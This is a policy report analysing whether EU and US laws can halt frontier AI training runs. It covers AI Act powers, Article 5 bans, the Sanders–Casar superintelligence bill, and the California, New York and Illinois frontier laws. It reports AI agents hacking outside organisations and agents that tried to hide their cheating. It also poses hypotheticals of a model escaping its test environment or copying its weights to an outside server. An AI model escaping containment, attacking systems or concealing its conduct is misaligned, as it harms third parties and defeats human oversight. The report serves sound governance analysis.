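Others read the Act more narrowly. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the Act, argue that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, focused on the moment a company places something on the market, which makes it awkward to apply to a model not yet on the market.

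There is a fairly strong case that the Commission can request information about a model during training. A provider has to notify the Commission of a planned model before or during the training run, and it would be strange if officials could receive the notice but not ask about it. The case for a power to evaluate the model is similarly strong, at least where the company clearly intends to sell it in Europe. A company that says its model is purely for research has a much better defence under the research exclusions.

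The Commission would find it harder to justify stopping a training run. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's presence on the market, so they hardly apply while the model is still in training. The Commission would have to rely on its power to require mitigation. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that mitigation could include cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the safety problems. The Commission could also try to order a pause in training if nothing else would adequately mitigate a risk. The company would reply that the Act lists its most drastic measures and that a halt to training isn't among them. No court has ruled on this, but the company's reading seems more natural.

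Binding commitments may offer a better route. A company facing possible action by the Commission could offer to suspend a training run, and the Commission could make the offer legally binding and fine the company for breaking it. This would be a real halt order, but it would require the company's consent.

The Commission may also run out of time. The company in the earlier example trains its model from March 1 to May 12, 2027. Suppose that on April 1 a half-trained version breaks out of its test environment and attacks another firm's servers. If this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gives the company until April 6 to send a first report. The Commission might then request information and give the company two weeks to reply, until April 20. Officials would then have about three weeks to find the reply inadequate, get access to the model, test it while it is still changing,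 and show that the risk is serious enough to demand mitigation. Training would probably finish first, unless the company chose to pause.

The Commission has indirect leverage. A developer that expects to lose its European customers may decide that a dangerous run isn't worth finishing, and a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is large enough for a board to take seriously. But a developer can also give up the European market and carry on elsewhere. It could even comply and carry on, because, as Pandit points out, a provider can say that it has shut down one model and is now using another. ControlAI's regulator could revoke a training licence and bring criminal charges, but the EU can do neither to a developer of general-purpose models.

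### The first requests

The AI Office first used these powers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it got them. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the office. Mondaq gives August 29, which can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests.

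One set of questions covered safety and security: how providers protect their models against threats from outsiders, their own staff and AI, whether they allow independent experts to test the models, and how they monitor use after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other set covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

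In an October interview reported by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the questions on safety and about 20 received those on copyright. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, but that looks like the total for both sets. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

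Mätzler reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to reply. Mondaq explains that a simple request about an AI system creates no duty to answer, although a false answer can bring a fine. It mentions no such exception for requests about models under Article 91, and says that providers who ignore these requests face fines. The companies therefore probably had to answer, but a reluctant one could cite the title to argue that it did not.

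The Commission has since focused on the incidents. Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient, according to Constantin, who relays Euronews's account but says that The Next Web had not independently verified it. The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

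In November the Commission went back to the two companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. For a halt this may be the most important question, since a developer that can't monitor a model can't judge whether it is safe to continue.

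By late November the Commission had apparently only asked questions. Three campaign and research groups were still urging it to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines, in an open letter whose signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The slow start isn't unusual. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, but none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year.

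### Who checks the developer's judgement?

The open letter objects that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The commercial pressure that worries Aguirre also gives a company a strong incentive to judge its own risk acceptable.

Under Article 92, the Commission doesn't have to accept a company's Model Report. If it doubts the company's tests, it can have its own experts test the model. In practice, it would need enough people who can test a frontier model, and timely access to the model.

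Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had about 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission announced another 38 at the end of July, yet The New Indian Express gives a figure of only about 125 for October, perhaps because the counts cover different groups. On any of these counts, the safety staff are few for a job that involves about ten of the world's most advanced developers. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

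The office can hire outside help, and it has invited bids for work that includes evaluating AI agents. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Virkkunen herself says the models are now so advanced that assessing them takes a great deal of expertise and time. The open letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute as well as their test results. That capacity would also help officials check the notices under Article 52.

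The Commission has already had trouble getting access to models. IAPP reported that, before access became compulsory, OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model while the Commission still had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Mythos because of US export control orders, and that an anonymous EU official admitted this could happen again. If American law forbids a company to share a model, the Commission could still be unable to test it even after threatening a fine or closing the European market.

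## Could the EU's list of banned AI practices be extended to superintelligence?

Lawmakers could add superintelligence to the practices banned by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but a new entry in the usual form would do very little to stop a training run. Article 5 bans companies and public bodies from selling or using AI in certain ways, whereas a halt has to ban building superintelligence. Breaching Article 5 can bring the Act's highest fines, and in 2026 lawmakers showed that they can pass a new ban within months when a scandal pushes them to.

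### What Article 5 forbids

The original list has eight entries and has applied since February 2, 2025. The first two ban AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The third bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unfair treatment. The fourth bans predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits. The other four, which concern faces and bodies, ban scraping photographs indiscriminately to build face-recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in schools, using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion, and live face recognition by police in public places.

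Several of these bans have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition to look for a kidnapping victim, prevent an imminent attack or find someone suspected of a serious crime, normally with prior approval from a judge or independent authority.

Most entries forbid the same three acts: placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service (which includes supplying it for the company's own use) and using it. They don't forbid development. A company can build a social-scoring system in Brussels and test it in its laboratory, and it breaks Article 5 only when it offers the system to somebody or starts using it for real. The face-scraping entry comes closest to banning development, because a database of faces is a step towards a product. But it bans only the tool that collects the photographs, and training a face-recognition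 model remains legal.

Drawing the line at sale or use is sensible for these practices, because a social-scoring system harms nobody until someone uses it to score people. But supporters of a halt fear that a superintelligent system could do damage from inside the laboratory, before its developer had sold or officially used it.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3% for the duties on general-purpose models. The Brussels Times reports that the AI Office enforces the bans when one company supplies both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. National authorities handle most other cases. The leading developers sell systems built on their own models, so the AI Office would be the main enforcer of a ban on superintelligence.

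### How the list grows

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of banned practices in Article 5 needs to change, and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, but it cannot change Article 5 that way. A new ban requires ordinary legislation, which the Commission proposes and the Parliament and the Council must both approve.

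The EU first extended the list in 2026, through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The proposal contained no new bans. Around the turn of the year, users of X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them children. In March 2026 the Parliament and the Council each added a ban to their negotiating positions. They reached a deal in May, and the Omnibus became law in July. According to The Brussels Times, the new entries cover AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, and they apply from December 2, 2026. The Omnibus therefore became law about seven months after the scandal, and the new bans take effect about eleven months after it.

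The Parliament and the governments added the bans themselves to a bill already before them, without waiting for the yearly review. This is encouraging for supporters of a halt because the Parliament and the governments could do the same with superintelligence the next time the Commission proposes to amend the Act.

Extending the list to superintelligence would be much harder politically, though. The Grok images had identifiable victims, millions of people had heard about them, and much of the material was already illegal. Hardly anyone defended making it. Superintelligence has no victims yet, experts disagree about the danger, and some of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build it. Eleven months is also long enough to complete the 72-day training run in the earlier example four times.

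The Parliament's version of the ban also exempted systems with effective safeguards against making the images. That is reasonable for an image generator, because anyone can test the safeguards by trying to get around them. But people disagree about whether any safeguard would be effective for superintelligence. A superintelligence ban with the same exception would work much like the existing duty to reduce systemic risk, with the developer first judging whether its own safeguards are effective.

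### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A US bill would permanently ban superintelligence, including its development. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says it would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence.

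The bill would also pause work on less extreme systems. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover any system trained on 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department would adjust the threshold every year.

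The pause could cause two problems. Developers often fix a dangerous flaw in a model by training it further, which a strict ban on modification would prevent. The pause also has no end date, so a Congress opposed to advanced AI could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, and an administration that wanted advanced AI could rush out weak rules.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. The Commission has no express power to take any of these steps with a model in training.

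People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company and cancels its charter.

| | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts it forbids | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | Developing, deploying, acquiring, distributing |
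| What it targets | Specific harmful or intrusive practices | Superintelligence, certain dangerous capabilities and, during the pause, systems trained on 10^25 operations or more |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Dissolution and forfeiture of assets |
| Prison | None in the Act itself | Up to 20 years |
| Status | In force | In committee |

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but reported that several current employees of leading AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including some in the industry,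 oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

### What exactly is banned?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued with the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so. Their September 23 release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Stan's account of the bill text matches the later version.

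Today's best chatbots do about as well as people at translation, programming, school mathematics and much legal drafting. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that they match humans across a broad range of tasks, so the early version would ban existing products. Under the later version, the prosecutor would have to show that a system outperforms humans in most domains.

Even "most" depends on how officials divide up the tasks. Suppose a model beats people on 55 of 100 tasks. If officials then merge two tasks it wins, "writing" and "summarising", and split one it fails, "running a business", into twelve that it also fails, the model beats people on 54 of 110 tasks, which is less than half. The sponsors also don't specify in their summary or release whether the humans in the comparison are average people or experts.

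Another Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, defines superintelligence differently. According to Congress Docket, its criteria include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. If a system must meet both, the definition excludes one that is superhuman at answering questions but does not act on its own. That exempts some useful tools, but a developer could also build such a system legally and someone else could add the autonomy later.

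The Sanders–Casar bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This avoids the argument about averages and experts, but nobody can safely test a system for that full ability.

### Can a court ban something that doesn't exist yet?

Legislatures have banned things before anyone had made them. In 2001, when nobody had cloned a human being, Britain made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. That law was workable because a doctor or a judge could recognise the banned act months before a birth. Superintelligence has no equivalent act, because training it would probably begin like training the next ordinary model, with the same chips and much of the same code.

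A prosecutor who brings a case before the system is finished would therefore have difficulty proving what the developer was building. The recklessness standard doesn't solve this, because it lowers only what the prosecutor must prove about the developer's state of mind. The sponsors' summary also includes penalties for attempts, but American courts usually convict people of an attempt only if they meant to commit the crime. A developer could say that it expected an excellent coding assistant, and expert witnesses would disagree about whether that was believable. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A regulator seeking an order to stop the run could succeed with less proof, but it would face the same disagreement among experts.

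Drafters can avoid this problem by banning something that a court can recognise earlier. A cap on training compute is the most obvious candidate and the closest to the cloning law, because officials can count operations during the run. The Sanders–Casar bill uses a compute threshold for its pause, but its permanent ban depends on capability. Once the pause ended, the threshold of 10^25 operations would determine which developers needed the department's permission, and a developer with permission could still dispute whether its next system was superintelligent.

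The bill also bans what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This approach is attractive because officials can test existing models for these abilities without having to prove that they lead to superintelligence.

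Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection looks fair, since the sponsors' release says that AI models can hack past restrictions, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating, which sounds a lot like deceiving humans.

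Many supporters of a halt would be happy to see such systems banned, but banning them is a different proposal from banning a future machine while leaving today's AI mostly alone. Casar has stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder reading, in which the new agency supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities. Some of these capabilities may be impossible to remove. A model that can write a convincing villain or play poker can also produce a convincing lie, so the department would have to decide how much deception, and in what circumstances, makes a system illegal.

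A legislature could also ban projects whose stated aim is superintelligence. The evidence would be easy to find, because some companies state the aim in their job adverts and investor presentations. A developer could evade the ban by keeping the aim quiet, but that would make it harder to recruit researchers and raise billions for it. The law would also have to define "superintelligence" carefully. Common Dreams reports that President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, so a company could claim to have meant ordinary AI.

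The presumption of intent in MIRI's draft treaty seems the best of these answers, because the state need only prove that an unauthorised run exceeded the compute limit. It would suit fines and stop orders better than prison sentences. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, so a law that made defendants disprove intent would probably be unconstitutional.

### Drafting the entry

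Suppose the EU put the Sanders–Casar definition into Article 5 in the list's usual form. The new entry might prohibit:

> the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use of an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

If a company in Lyon set out to build a superintelligent system, a ban added to the EU's list wouldn't apply during training, because the list covers only placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Act's exclusion for research and development before release would cover the company's laboratory tests. After training, the company would have a set of weights, which the Act treats as a model. The ban would apply to AI systems, and a model needs a further component, such as a user interface, to become one.

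The entry could first apply when the company starts using the system in-house, since putting into service includes a company's own use. Officials would then have to show that the system meets the definition. The company might reply that it uses the system only for scientific research, which the Act also excludes. Even if officials won, they would be enforcing the ban against a superintelligence that already existed.

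The ban would not apply to some other developers at all, because the Act doesn't cover AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or a foreign laboratory that keeps its system and its results out of the EU. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher. On a literal reading, a laboratory with 200 staff, billions from investors and no revenue would face a maximum fine of zero, because 7% of its revenue is zero.

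The EU could fix most of these problems by adding development to the forbidden acts, extending the entry to models, lifting the research exclusions for it, replacing the capability test with a compute threshold and setting a minimum size for the maximum fine. Ordinary legislation could make all of these changes, but together they would amount to a new law placed inside Article 5.

Such an extension might also be open to challenge in court. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to make rules for its internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because the ban went beyond that power, although the court later upheld an EU ban on selling some kinds of oral tobacco. A ban on training models that nobody plans to sell is further from the market than either. The Commission could answer that, without a common rule, member states would pass conflicting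 bans and split the market for AI and computing services. Member states wouldn't have this difficulty. Because the Act doesn't cover research and development before release, France could probably make the Lyon company's training run a crime under its own law.

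## Do the California, New York and Illinois laws control frontier development or only make it public?

American states, like France, can generally regulate what a laboratory does inside their borders even if it has nothing to sell. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on companies that train frontier models. All three laws cover some of what those companies do in-house, but they mostly make frontier development public. They require a large developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. None of them lets a state refuse permission for a training run or expressly lets officials stop one.

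### Who California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer with 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. The law doesn't cover the model in the earlier European example, which used 5 × 10^25 operations.

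The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer. The statute has no rule for synthetic data or the parent of a distilled model. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal government contract, which could matter for military models.

Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, though it acknowledged that their models might become dangerous later and that another law might then be needed. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue isn't large under this test, however big its model. It still has to publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.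 But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general can't use them against a start-up that ignores these duties.

### Rules the developer writes for itself

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

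The framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased weights, and manages the danger from models it uses in-house. None of the ten covers when the company would stop training, and the state doesn't set a maximum level of risk.

A company breaches SB 53 by departing from its own framework, so a cautious company has some reason to promise less. Suppose two companies each discover during testing that their model can copy its own weights to an outside server. Company A has promised in its framework to stop training until it has fixed the problem, while Company B has promised a review by senior staff. If both continue training without a pause, Company A has broken the law, but Company B has not, provided it held the review, even though the danger is the same.

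Company A could also change its promise. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The statute doesn't specify whether the company can rely on the change before publishing it. But the change would be public, so customers, journalists and legislators could object. Company B can't tell the public that it would stop training if it doesn't intend to, because the law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

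A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Nobody has to read the report before the model is released, and a model used only inside the company doesn't need one. The main safeguards for such a model are the framework and the regular confidential summaries of internal-use risk sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

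### Whistleblowers and fines

Employees may be the first to notice that a company has stopped following its framework. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

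These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training software would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California's statute already requires an anonymous channel, although the same article presents the Illinois one as an improvement on California's law.

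The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while the EU's maximum is at least 3%. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might bring several penalties. An employee can ask a court for an order against retaliation, but the statute doesn't provide for court orders to make a developer follow its framework. The attorney general could try California's general law on unfair competition, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful practices. Even if that worked, the court would only be enforcing the company's own framework.

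### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature originally went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE bill as passed in June 2025, forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention. It also required appropriate safeguards against such a risk and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction.

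The state set that limit, so a developer couldn't have escaped it by writing a weaker framework. It also applied to some internal activity, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as releasing it. The ban exempted training and developing the model, so it couldn't have stopped a training run. But the bill didn't clearly exempt using one frontier model to develop another, so the attorney general could have argued that the ban covered automated AI research where the risk was unreasonable. AI systems that improve other AIs are among the things ControlAI most wants to prohibit.

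The 2025 bill also dealt with distillation, which the EU's counting rules handle badly. It covered a distilled model if the parent was a frontier model and the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The small model in the earlier example, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $7 million at $2 an hour, so the bill would have covered it if the parent qualified.

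Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The changes replaced the entire 2025 text with the current version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and contains neither the ban nor the separate duty to have safeguards.

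| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations |
| Deploying at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
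| Court orders | Yes | None in the Act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Statement the developer must file to operate | None | Yes |

Hochul had a point about specificity, because the bill didn't define an unreasonable risk. A company facing a $30 million penalty might fairly want to know which risks counted. Still, American courts routinely judge whether people have taken unreasonable risks in negligence cases. The legislature could also have kept the ban and had a regulator define the term.

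Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the framework and transparency-report duties as identical to California's, but the wording differs slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York's officials therefore have slightly better grounds for rejecting a vague framework.

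### What developers must register

The amended Act added a filing requirement that looks like a licence. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file if it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly in New York. The statement goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

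In the statement, a developer gives only its business names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts, and its significant owners. For a private company, these are everyone who has owned at least 5% in the past five years. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information or a model's ownership changes, and pays a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. If a developer fails to file, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

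This register lists developers, whereas Aguirre's plan calls for one that lists training runs. With 100,000 H100s, a company could complete about 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP between renewals without mentioning any of them in its statement. The office can't reject a complete statement on the grounds that a model looks dangerous, even though the same department grants and revokes licences for banks and insurers.

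The register could grow, however. Developers must include in the statement whatever information the office requires. The office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it might start asking about planned runs and how many chips a company has. A developer could argue that this goes beyond the Act, but the Act allows further reporting rules that promote safety and transparency, so the office would have a decent case. It would then have much of the register that halt plans need, but developers still would not need its permission for a run.

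From the same date, Illinois will require developers to file an almost identical statement with the state's emergency management agency and renew it every year.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois is the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

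The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The company has to retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Illinois's requirement to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record of compliance to examine.

Under the Illinois law, an auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosures, explains any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. This is narrower than the examination of the models themselves suggested by the title of the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. In the earlier example, an auditor would report that Company A broke its promise to stop training, but would have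 to find Company B compliant if it had held its review and met its other duties.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This improves on California's law, under which officials depend mostly on what the company publishes and on employees who speak up. Under the Illinois law, the company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies or notes.

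Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it, with redactions and a summary, and send the redacted version to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The Act is unclear about whether officials can get the full report. Its access clause gives them a copy "with redactions", which can cover trade secrets, but another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from public disclosure. A company with an embarrassing report would probably rely on the access clause, and the attorney general might then have to go to court to read the most important passage.

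### California's new rules for auditors

California still doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover who may carry out assessments and how, CIO Dive reported.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations". According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating them. The agency will designate organizations that have shown they can assess an AI model's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. Each designated organization must report annually to the agency and the legislature. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

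Earlier versions were more ambitious. One would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and decertify those that failed their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Decertifying a model could have removed this valuable legal defence, but it wouldn't have banned the model. The legislature's summary of the final law includes neither this presumption nor the state commission proposed in later drafts.

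According to a summary reproduced by CalMatters, AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, and members of the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. According to a California Legislature analysis, a 2025 version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform. If the final law kept that definition, the registry may have little effect on frontier models for now, because SB 53 requires no audits.

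An auditor in California may therefore examine a model at the developer's invitation and publish or report its findings, within the terms the two agree. Neither summary mentions a power to enter a company uninvited, order changes, or delay a training run or release. California will require some auditors of AI models to register before they do audits from 2029, but it has no plans to require training runs to be registered before they start.

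### An audit compared with a licence

ControlAI's training licence is a useful comparison with the Illinois audit, because both put somebody other than the developer in a position to judge.

| | Annual audit in Illinois | ControlAI's training licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner | The developer | The state, whose regulator decides on the application |
| When the examination happens | Once a year | Before training starts |
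| What the examiner decides | Whether the company followed the Act and its own framework | Whether the plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down are good enough |
| After a bad finding | The company publishes it, and the attorney general may sue for a penalty | The developer can't start, or loses its permission |
| Whether anyone can refuse | No | Yes |

Even a harsh audit has no automatic consequence. Illinois can fine a company for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework, up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, but the company can pay the fine and keep training.

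Timing is as much of a problem as the size of the fine. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s begins a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP the day after its auditor leaves:

3 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

If the auditor returns a year later, the model has been finished for nine months.

The choice of auditor also creates a conflict of interest. SB 315 bars the auditor and the company from holding financial interests in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. California's registry is a modest step in that direction, although Illinois's audits start a year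 before the registry has to open.

An auditor can check what a company did, while a regulator deciding on a licence application can judge only its plans. Halt plans would need both audits and licensing, and the regulator ControlAI proposes would need the same scarce specialists as the auditors. If Illinois's audits create a profession of people who understand how frontier laboratories work, a later licensing law would be easier to run.

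### Why the drafters chose disclosure

At the start of SB 53, the California legislature says that the leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It expected standard, compulsory reports to give the government accurate information and use the companies' expertise without burdening companies behind the frontier. It also wanted to balance the risks against benefits such as advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting. According to a legislative analysis, three advocacy groups (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) sponsored the bill, so its reliance on reporting wasn't simply a concession to industry.

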